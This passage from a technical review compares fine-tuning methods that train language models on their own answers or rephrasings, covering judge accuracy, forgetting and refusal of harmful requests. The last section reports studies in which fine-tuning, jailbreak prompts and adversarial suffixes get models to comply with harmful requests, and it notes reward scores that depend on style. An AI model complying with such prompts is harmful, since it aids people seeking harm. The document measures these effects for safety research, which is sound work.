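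*Revisiting NLI* (2025) tests only whether the candidate implies the gold answer, not the reverse, so it accepts extra detail. This is reasonable for scoring a benchmark but riskier for selecting training data. If the gold answer is "1889", the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and was designed by Le Corbusier" passes, and the model is then also trained on the false claim about the designer.

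Embedding similarity has the opposite weakness to two-way entailment, because it can be high even when a target contradicts the gold answer. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, its average cosine similarity to the original was 0.91. *RAFT*, described earlier, accepts rephrasings with a similarity of at least 0.8. Unless RAFT's embedding model is much more sensitive to such changes, its filter would accept many rephrasings that contradict the gold answer.

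### Checking the result, then the reasoning

Wang and colleagues used a two-stage check for their rewriter, with a rule followed by a model judge. This check can catch the muffin target whose steps contradict its result, and it saves compute by not running the judge on answers that are clearly wrong. But it also rejects any correct answer that the rule fails to recognise and sound reasoning that the judge wrongly marks as flawed.

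Which targets pass the check depends on the second judge, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge they have not audited against human labels. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gives some reason for caution. It used a process reward model, which scores reasoning step by step. When the researchers rephrased the responses of a model trained on these scores, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so the scores depended partly on style.

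The two-stage check accepts a target only if both the rules and the model approve it, while the hybrid check requires approval from only one. Suppose that the rules accept 86% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, that the model accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that their errors are independent. The two-stage check then accepts 77% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, while the hybrid check accepts 99% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones.

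### How many accepted answers are wrong

A judge's accuracy is not the accuracy of the resulting training set. Let $a$ now be the chance that the model's answer really is right. (In the derivations above, $a$ was the chance that the judge accepts it, which is the same thing only if the judge is perfect.) If the judge errs at rate $e$ on right and wrong answers alike, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

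$$w = \frac{(1-a)\,e}{a(1-e) + (1-a)\,e}$$

The numerator counts wrong answers the judge accepts, and the denominator counts everything it accepts. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, $s$ replaces $1-e$ and $f$ replaces $e$ in the formula. The table compares three judges: one with the error rate found on NQ, one with the rate found on GSM8K, and a strict one that resembles a rule-based verifier.

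| Model is right | Wrong share, $e = 0.14$ | Wrong share, $e = 0.04$ | Wrong share, $s = 0.86$, $f = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 59% | 27% | 9% |

The same judge can therefore be good enough for an easy task but let through too many wrong answers on a hard one. If both of the judge's error rates equal $e$, half of the accepted answers are wrong when the model's accuracy $a$ also equals $e$. The strict judge in the last column falsely rejects as many answers as the first, but accepts far fewer wrong ones.

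The problem may actually be worse on hard tasks, because judges also tend to make more mistakes on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison in which general language models were about 20 points less accurate as judges on hard items.

On NQ, the judge accepted 66% of the model's own answers and was wrong on 14% of the audited examples. If the audited examples are typical of the model's answers, between 0% and 21% of the accepted answers were wrong. The share is 0% if every error was a false rejection and 21% (14 of every 66) if every error was a false acceptance. If the judge erred equally often on right and wrong answers, the model was right 72% of the time and about 6% of the accepted answers were wrong. Narrowing the range would require separate figures for the two kinds of error, which Gupta and colleagues do not report.

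*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a judge that accepts almost every answer looks accurate when most answers are right. If the model is right 86% of the time, a judge that always replies "True" is 86% accurate, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Which error costs more

After a false rejection, the model still trains on a correct text, either a rephrasing or the gold answer, but it drifts somewhat further from the base model. A false acceptance trains the model on a mistake it already makes and removes the gold answer that could have corrected it from the training set.

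Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that such mistakes are worse than random errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the reward on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's score on MATH-500 from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, replacing 10% of the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but errors that consistently favour the model's own mistakes do not average out as random errors do.

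A moderate number of false acceptances may still do little damage. Zhang trained one group of models with MBPP's original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests. After 400 steps, the two groups' scores on held-out exercises differed by 0.2 points, and a difference of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The wrong programs that earned rewards were mostly of kinds the untrained models already wrote, and they did not become more common during training. This was reinforcement learning on small models, so it is only indirect evidence about S3FT. Wu and colleagues found a small loss after training a model only on its own wrong programs, which also suggests that false acceptances may do little damage.

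On balance, a developer should prefer a strict judge, but not one so strict that it rejects most correct answers. Nearly all the targets would then be gold answers, which would defeat the purpose of the method.

### Auditing a judge before use

A few hours of human labelling can measure both errors. The sample should come from the actual base model and prompts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) is a good example. A mathematically trained author independently judged 177 outputs, of which the program under test had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The authors had abandoned a set of hand-written test cases in favour of this audit.

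For S3FT, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Write down what counts as equivalent: which facts must appear, whether the working must be valid, and whether extra detail is allowed.
2. Test the judge on cases with known verdicts. Following Xin's method, add a full stop or a line break to gold answers, which the judge should still accept, and then change a number by one, which it should reject. For a model judge, add empty answers and gold answers from other questions.
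3. Generate answers to at least several hundred training questions and run the judge on them. Draw random samples of accepted and rejected answers separately, and do the same for rephrasings.
4. Have people label the samples without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the answers are open-ended, have two people label each one and settle disagreements.
5. Calculate the share of accepted answers that are wrong and the share of rejected answers that are right, both overall and for each type or difficulty of question.

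Suppose the judge accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400, and people label 150 from each group. They find that 12 of the accepted answers are wrong and 30 of the rejected answers are right. Scaling up to the full groups gives an estimated 48 wrong answers among the 600 accepted and 80 right answers among the 400 rejected.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 552 | 48 | 600 |
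| Rejected | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 632 | 368 | 1,000 |

About 8% of the model's own answers in the training set would be wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 5% to 13%. The judge accepts 87% of right answers (552 of 632) and 13% of wrong ones (48 of 368). If the model were right only 10% of the time on a harder task and these rates stayed the same, about 57% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

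*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two rates to correct a model's measured accuracy for the judge's errors, and calculates confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. Running the judge on more unlabelled answers does not remove that uncertainty. If people find no errors among 150 accepted answers, the true share of wrong ones could still be about 2%.

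If the share of wrong answers is too high, the developer can make the judge stricter, choose a different model as judge, or use gold answers for the types of question where the judge fails. After any change to the judge, the developer needs a fresh labelled sample, because a judge adjusted to fix the errors in one sample will score better on that sample than on new answers.

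## Results on the new task and on general ability

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 trained models on targets the models wrote themselves and measured both the gain on the new task and the loss elsewhere. In all four, models generally kept more of their other abilities than after standard SFT. On the new task, the first three studies found scores about equal to those from training on gold answers, or better, but the latest found that training on prompted rephrasings loses much of the gain. The two studies from 2024 used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama 2, which stronger open models have long since replaced, so they are best read as first results.

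### Selective Self-Rehearsal: own answers and gold answers

In the 2024 study, Gupta and colleagues taught Mistral to decline when a document does not contain the answer to a question. The base model answered well when the document contained the answer, but it often made one up when the document did not. They trained one set of models on MultiDoc2Dial, a collection of conversations about documents, and another on NQ. They also tested the models on a dataset none of them had trained on, MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs.

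Classification accuracy in the table is the share of questions for which the model correctly chose to answer or decline. Recall is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the model's answer, measured only on questions the model correctly chose to answer. Combined recall covers all questions. It gives full marks for correctly declining and zero for wrongly answering or declining.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Classification accuracy | Recall | Combined recall |
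|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | MultiDoc2Dial | Base model | 63.5 | 62.8 | 41.6 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | MultiDoc2Dial | Standard SFT | 86.0 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | MultiDoc2Dial | Self-Rehearsal | 83.4 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| – | NQ | Base model | 55.7 | 78.4 | 49.3 |
| NQ | NQ | Standard SFT | 79.8 | 64.8 | 71.2 |
| NQ | NQ | Self-Rehearsal | 80.8 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| – | MuSiQue | Base model | 69.8 | 83.6 | 61.7 |
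| MultiDoc2Dial | MuSiQue | Standard SFT | 71.1 | 55.3 | 48.8 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | MuSiQue | Self-Rehearsal | 73.0 | 83.0 | 65.3 |

On MultiDoc2Dial, the task the models were trained on, standard SFT was slightly better at deciding when to answer, but Self-Rehearsal gave answers with much higher recall. However, recall favours long answers, and training on gold answers makes the model brief. Two people also rated answers to 50 of the questions from 0 to 4, and they did not prefer Self-Rehearsal's answers to standard SFT's. The average ratings were 3.03 for standard SFT, 2.95 for Self-Rehearsal and 2.60 for the base model.

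The advantage was clearer on MuSiQue, where the raters gave Self-Rehearsal 2.78, the base model 2.47 and standard SFT 1.83. One question was which county a politician was born in. The standard SFT model, trained on gold answers, answered with the town, while the Self-Rehearsal model also used the paragraph about the town and answered with the county.

Gupta and colleagues measured general ability with four benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems, which the models had not trained on in this experiment. After training on MultiDoc2Dial, the average drop was 16.7 for standard SFT and 2.3 for Self-Rehearsal. After training on NQ, the drops were 12.7 and 2.0.

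The study's table labels these figures as percentage changes in the base model's scores, so they are probably relative changes rather than percentage points. On that reading, the average score fell by 8.9 points after standard SFT on MultiDoc2Dial and by 1.2 points after Self-Rehearsal. Most of the loss from standard SFT was on GSM8K (31.0%) and TruthfulQA (25.3%), while MMLU and HellaSwag each fell by 5.2%.

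### Rewrite-SDFT: rephrasings of every gold answer

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat separately on function calls (OpenFunctions), word problems (GSM8K) and programming (2,000 examples from the MagiCoder dataset). They tested each model on all three skills, using HumanEval for programming.

| Training data | Targets | Function calls | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
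| OpenFunctions | Gold answers | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| OpenFunctions | Rephrasings | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | Gold answers | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| GSM8K | Rephrasings | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 |
| MagiCoder | Gold answers | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| MagiCoder | Rephrasings | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 |

On the new task, the two kinds of target performed about equally well. The function-call scores are all multiples of 1/112, which suggests that the test had 112 questions and that the 1.8-point lead there is a difference of two questions. The deficit on HumanEval is one problem. The 2.5-point lead on GSM8K was measured on 1,319 questions, but it is still less than twice the error expected from the choice of questions alone.

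The benefit of rephrasings for other skills varied. After training on function calls, the model kept nearly all of its ability in mathematics with rephrasings but lost 7.9 points with gold answers. After training on MagiCoder, its function-call accuracy fell sharply with both kinds of target, from 19.6% to 3.6% with gold answers and to 8.0% with rephrasings.

Most of these runs used low-rank adaptation. When Yang and colleagues trained all the weights on GSM8K instead, function-call accuracy fell to 5.4% with gold answers and 16.1% with rephrasings. Training all the weights did more damage, so there was more loss for rephrasings to prevent. They also tried a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training the Llama 3 model on function calls lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 81.6% to 77.8% with gold answers and 79.5% with rephrasings. Its function-call accuracy rose from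 41.1% to 42.9% with gold answers and 43.8% with rephrasings, and those two results differ by only one question.

In another experiment, they replaced a growing share of the gold answers with rephrasings, from none to all. As the share rose, benchmark scores improved, the model's outputs stayed closer to the base model's, and its weights moved less. Adding more training examples had the opposite effect. A steady trend is better evidence than a comparison of two runs, which could differ by chance. But the trend doesn't isolate the cause, because rephrasings also differ from gold answers in length and detail.

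Training on OpenFunctions changed scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and three similar tests of general knowledge by less than a point with either kind of target, even though the model trained on gold answers lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on GSM8K.

### S3FT: own answers, rephrasings and gold answers

In their 2025 study, Gupta and colleagues again used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and compared S3FT with standard SFT and rewrite-SDFT. The table shows each method's accuracy on the new task.

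| New task | Base model | Gold answers | Rephrasings | S3FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.3 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| MBPP | 22.2 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| NQ | 64.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 67.1 |

These are single runs. If we treat the test questions as a random sample, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.9 points on GSM8K and 3.0 points on the 500 test exercises of MBPP. S3FT's lead over gold answers is about two standard errors on both tasks, but its lead over rephrasings is only a little more than one. This is reasonable evidence that S3FT beat standard SFT here, and weak evidence that using the model's own answers first was better than rephrasing everything.

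The NQ result is odd because standard SFT made the model worse at the task it was trained on. In the 2024 study, standard SFT on NQ considerably improved the same base model. The later study used a learning rate ten times as high and a different measure, in which the base Mistral model judged whether answers were correct. It may favour full sentences like its own over the short phrases that models learn from gold answers.

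Gupta and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The base model averaged 64.6 across the four tests. Standard SFT lowered the average by 4.4 points after training on GSM8K, 2.7 on MBPP and 5.8 on NQ. S3FT lowered it by 2.5 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MBPP and 2.5 on NQ. The paper's running text gives the S3FT drop for MBPP as 2.5, but its table shows that this figure belongs to NQ. The next table separates TruthfulQA from the other three tests.

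| New task | Targets | Average drop | Drop on TruthfulQA | Average drop on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gold answers | 4.4 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | Rephrasings | 3.4 | 8.5 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | S3FT | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| MBPP | Gold answers | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| MBPP | Rephrasings | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| MBPP | S3FT | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| NQ | Gold answers | 5.8 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| NQ | Rephrasings | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
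| NQ | S3FT | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

TruthfulQA, a benchmark about misconceptions, accounts for 60% to 73% of the total drop after standard SFT. S3FT reduced the drop by between 0.5 and 1.6 points on the other three tests. Gupta and colleagues describe S3FT as halving the loss of general ability. Their arithmetic is fair, but most of that reduction was on TruthfulQA.

### The trained rewriter and its rivals

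Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the four. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 50,000 mathematics problems with five methods. They used the same settings for every SFT run and the same check for every kind of rewritten target. "Own answers first" in the table is their version of *Mind the Gap*, which uses the same order of targets as S3FT. "Reinforcement learning" is GRPO applied directly to the model. The mathematics average covers five tests, and the general average covers the exam collections described earlier.

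| Method | Llama 1B: maths | Llama 1B: general | Llama 3B: maths | Llama 3B: general | Mistral 7B: maths | Mistral 7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.4 | 27.3 | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Gold answers | 15.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| Prompted rephrasings | 13.8 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| Own answers first | 12.9 | 24.4 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
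| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 25.9 | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |
| Trained rewriter | 15.1 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

The paper reports its results as relative changes, which look large because the base models score low. On Mistral, for example, the trained rewriter raised the mathematics score by 55%, or 5.9 points.

Prompted rephrasings did much worse on the new task than in the earlier studies. On the 3B Llama model, they raised the mathematics average by 5.0%, about a third of the 15.4% gain from gold answers. They produced 46% of the gold-answer gain on the 1B model and 66% on Mistral. The trained rewriter's rephrasings produced 76% of that gain on the 3B model and 90% on the 1B model, and on Mistral they raised the average more than gold answers did.

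Preferring the model's own answers did not reliably help. Compared with rephrasing everything, it raised mathematics scores on two models and lowered them on the 1B model. General ability was only 0.1 points higher on the 3B model and 0.9 points lower on Mistral. These results fit poorly with S3FT, since the model's own answers should be the targets that change it least.

Reinforcement learning preserved general ability about as well as the trained rewriter on the Llama models, but its gains in mathematics were no better than those from prompted rephrasings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a weak learning signal on hard problems. The model almost never receives a reward on problems it rarely solves, and the method does not provide the gold solution. Reinforcement learning took 33.4 GPU-hours on the 3B model, compared with 45.5 for the rewriter and all its later steps.

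One of the five mathematics tests, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so a single problem moves the average by half a point. The 3B model trained on gold answers solved three more AMC23 problems than the base model, which accounts for 1.5 of the 2.9 points gained. Without that test, the gain is 1.8 points for gold answers, 1.5 for the trained rewriter and about 0.5 for both prompted methods, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking is also the same over several random seeds, where the 3B model averaged 21.8 with gold answers, 21.7 with the trained rewriter and 19.9 with prompted rephrasings.

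The same pattern appeared in two other subjects, again with the 3B model. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 73.8% with gold answers, 68.8% with prompted rephrasings, 68.1% with own answers first and 73.6% with the rewriter trained on mathematics. On medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 64.8%, 58.5%, 61.9% and 63.9% with the same four methods, in that order. Training on gold answers lowered general ability by 8.6 points for logic puzzles and 9.6 points for medical questions, while using the rewriter lowered it by 1.9 and 2.0 points.

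### The four studies side by side

The table gives gains on the new task and losses elsewhere, both in percentage points relative to the base model. For Selective Self-Rehearsal, the gain is in combined recall and the loss is converted from percentages. For rewrite-SDFT, the loss is the average over the two skills the model was not trained on, and a negative loss is an improvement. The studies use different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

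| Method | Model | New task | Gain: gold answers | Gain: self-written targets | Loss: gold answers | Loss: self-written targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Self-Rehearsal | Mistral 7B | MultiDoc2Dial | 18.6 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| Selective Self-Rehearsal | Mistral 7B | NQ | 21.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Rewrite-SDFT | Llama 2 7B | Function calls | 15.2 | 17.0 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| Rewrite-SDFT | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
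| Rewrite-SDFT | Llama 2 7B | Programming | 5.5 | 4.9 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| S3FT | Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 13.1 | 16.6 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| S3FT | Mistral 7B | MBPP | 10.6 | 17.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| S3FT | Mistral 7B | NQ | −4.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Prompted rephrasings | Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Prompted rephrasings | Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 2.9 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Prompted rephrasings | Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 4.8 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
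| Trained rewriter | Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained rewriter | Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 2.9 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Trained rewriter | Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 3.0 |

Training on self-written targets reduced the loss of general ability in every row. It gave better results on the new task than training on gold answers in seven of the eight rows from the earlier studies, but in only one of the six from Wang and colleagues.

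### Why the studies disagree about the new task

A natural explanation is the quality of the gold answers. The terse human solutions in GSM8K and the short phrases in NQ may teach a model to skip useful steps, and rephrasing puts those steps back. But Wang and colleagues used solutions that already contain step-by-step working, many of them written by strong models. A small model may well make such solutions worse by rephrasing them.

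*How2Everything* (2026) offers some support for the first half of this explanation. The paper reports fine-tuning models on reference instructions for everyday procedures and scoring their answers with a metric that accepts any valid procedure free of critical failures. The instruction-tuned OLMo-3-7B's score fell from 30.2 to 22.1, and its average answer shrank from 102 tokens to 74. Two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models also got slightly worse. But the Qwen3-8B model without instruction tuning lost only 0.3 points, even though its answers shortened by about as much, from 112 tokens to 88.

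Other results count against it. Zhao and colleagues trained on NuminaMath, one of the two collections from which Wang and colleagues drew their problems, and got the opposite result. Gold solutions lowered the mathematics average of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15.4 to 11.4, while a set of the model's own answers and rephrasings raised it to 19.1. Both runs used the ordinary SFT loss. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 21.7 to 23.2 with gold solutions and to 30.3 with own answers and rephrasings. In *ReDraft*, Zhang and colleagues used gold answers from GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than the ones they trained, yet the models gained slightly more on average from revisions of their own wrong answers (56.9 points) than from the gold answers (52.9).

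Zhao and colleagues' test method may explain part of the conflict over NuminaMath. They sampled 16 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and averaged the results. At that temperature, a model that spreads its probability over many next tokens will sometimes pick a bad one, even if its most probable answer is correct. Training a model on its own correct answers may concentrate its probabilities more than training it on solutions by others. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by scoring the same models with greedy decoding, which would remove most of the effect.

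Wu and colleagues provide a useful check because they trained separately on the model's own answers and on its rephrasings of reference answers. The table gives the relative change in the score on the new task.

| Model and new task | Gold answers | Rephrasings | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8% | −4.7% | +5.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8% | −28.8% | +9.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2% | −9.6% | +1.6% |
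| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8% | +4.8% | +9.6% |

Training on the model's own answers improved the score every time, while training on rephrasings gave worse scores than training on gold answers in two of the four cases. One of these was Llama on MBPP, where the gold programs are short, so short gold answers do not guarantee that rephrasing will help. The results also suggest that much of S3FT's success came from the model's own answers. They don't explain why own answers helped so little in Wang and colleagues' work.

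The best-supported explanation is that the way a model rephrases matters. The trained rewriter started from the same base model and the same gold solutions as the prompted rephrasings, and it recovered most or all of the gain, so rephrasing does not have to lose what the gold solutions teach. The comparison of rewards described earlier suggests that the gain came from favouring probable and varied text rather than from the higher acceptance rate, but that comparison used only one model. Nobody has varied the quality of the gold answers while keeping the model, questions and training settings the same, so the contrast between terse and detailed gold answers remains a plausible but untested explanation.

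The gold-answer baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* had difficulty reproducing the forgetting that one earlier study attributed to standard SFT.

### Tests on newer models

Li and colleagues included rewrite-SDFT as a baseline in their 2026 experiments with *RAFT*, so their results are a partial replication on newer models. They trained three models on about 2,000 question-and-answer pairs in each of five subjects, such as science and law. The table shows averages over the subjects and includes both MS-Bench and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

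| Model | Targets | New subject | MS-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | None (base model) | 10.6 | 68.0 | 31.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Gold answers | 12.8 | 61.5 | 24.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Rephrasings | 13.1 | 60.3 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (base model) | 7.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gold answers | 15.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rephrasings | 14.5 | 36.1 | 48.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | None (base model) | 11.6 | 52.5 | 55.5 |
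| Phi-4-mini | Gold answers | 17.1 | 31.5 | 53.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Rephrasings | 17.4 | 33.6 | 53.8 |

Rephrasings scored higher than gold answers in five of the nine comparisons and lower in four, never by more than 2.1 points, which is close to a failed replication. Training on gold answers caused plenty of forgetting, with Phi-4-mini losing 21 points on MS-Bench, but rephrasings prevented only a tenth of that loss. The base models answered 7% to 12% of the questions on the new subjects correctly, so the targets mostly contained facts the models did not know. Perhaps a rephrasing of an unfamiliar fact is nearly as improbable to the model as the original, but Li and colleagues did not measure this.

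The results for *ReDraft* are much more favourable. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on earlier benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points after training on revisions and 16.6 after training on gold answers. For clock reading and picture order, the two tasks that the base models could hardly do, the losses were 2.2 and 7.8 points, and the gains on the tasks themselves were 79.4 and 73.8. Revising a wrong answer differs from rephrasing a gold one, so these results support the general idea of staying close to the model's own wording more than they support S3FT.

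### Weaknesses in the designs

The models in the four main studies have between 1 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models solve more of the training questions on their own and rephrase better, which should help the method. But they may also forget less under standard SFT, leaving less forgetting for the method to prevent. None of the four studies tests this.

Only Wang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with several random seeds, and only on one model. Many of the differences between methods are a few points or less, and some amount to only one or two test questions. Each of the four papers proposes the method that does best in its own tests. The only results for rewrite-SDFT on models released since mid-2024 come from researchers who used it only as a baseline, and they may have put less effort into making it work.

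The retention tests are narrower than the phrase "general ability" suggests. Both studies by Gupta and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, apart from GSM8K in the 2024 study of Selective Self-Rehearsal. The software they used for S3FT normally scores such tests by comparing the probabilities of the given options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Wang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, but their models had to reason in writing and put the letter of the answer in a box. Their 3B Llama model lost 12.8 points on MMLU after standard SFT, while Mistral in the S3FT study lost 1.7 after standard SFT on GSM8K. The models and data differ, but part of the larger loss could come from failing to give the letter in the required form.

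Multiple-choice scores can also miss serious damage. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the model that stopped recognising when a question was not about food could still pick the right option in an exam. Of the four papers, only the one by Yang and colleagues tests general helpfulness in free-form answers and refusals of harmful requests. On those tests, the differences between training on gold answers and training on rephrasings were far larger than on any knowledge benchmark.

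## Results on refusal of harmful requests and on helpfulness

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained each model for one epoch on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and gave it 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5. The share rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Adding 500 safety examples to the training data lowered the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure only to 19.7%.

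### Where the finding stands now

More recent results depend heavily on the model and the data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful responses usually became more common in the first one or two epochs, then less common. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the smallest model, Llama 1B, was less safe on average.

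Other studies still find clear damage to safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems and tested it on WildJailbreak, which contains prompts designed to get around refusals (jailbreaks). The share of harmful responses rose from 10.5% to 22.9%.

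Small differences between single runs mean little here. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated each training run with five random seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed.

### Safety tests of rewrite-SDFT

Yang and colleagues tested refusals on AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, first as written and then with adversarial suffixes added, which are strings of text optimised to make a model comply. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. All figures in the table are percentages.

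| Model and training data | Targets | Safe responses | Safe responses with suffix | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None (base model) | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Gold answers | 82.1 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Rephrasings | 87.1 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenFunctions | Gold answers | 98.3 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenFunctions | Rephrasings | 99.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
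| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Gold answers | 81.7 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Rephrasings | 97.3 | 72.7 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | None (base model) | 95.6 | 94.8 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenFunctions | Gold answers | 88.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenFunctions | Rephrasings | 92.1 | 96.2 | 82.2 |

(The Dolly row for rephrasings uses the "Using" prompt described earlier. The main table in the paper combines scores from both prompts.)

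Training on rephrasings produced safer models than training on gold answers in every comparison, but it prevented only some of the loss of safety from fine-tuning. Judging from the percentages, the test had 520 requests. The model gave an unsafe response to one of them before fine-tuning. After training on GSM8K, it gave unsafe responses to 93 with gold answers and 67 with rephrasings. Rephrasing therefore prevented 28% of the added unsafe responses, and 32% when the requests had a suffix. On Dolly, it prevented 86% without a suffix and 74% with one.

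Yang and colleagues counted refusals by searching each response for set phrases, which adds uncertainty. A response that apologises and then complies can count as safe, while a refusal in unfamiliar words counts as unsafe. They also used suffixes fixed in advance, and a suffix optimised against one version of a model may stop working after almost any change to the weights. This could explain why some fine-tuned models resisted the suffixes better than their base models did.

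### Style or lost safety training

Style could account for much of the damage from training on gold answers. GSM8K's solutions are terse, and a model trained on them may become terse on other tasks too. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that GPT-4 favours longer responses as a judge, which can inflate the AlpacaEval win rates of wordy models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) provides a corrected score that reduces this bias, but Yang and colleagues report the uncorrected win rate. The fall from 66.0 to 23.4 may therefore reflect the length of the answers more than their usefulness.

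Learning to answer tersely may also make a model less likely to refuse. A typical refusal is a polite sentence or two with an explanation. A model that has learned to start with a calculation or a bare phrase may start its response to a harmful request the same way, and each later token depends on that opening.

In an extreme case, the response is neither a refusal nor helpful. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it answered many harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, wrongly marked many of these letters as unsafe. A search for refusal phrases would also misclassify them, because they contain no refusal.

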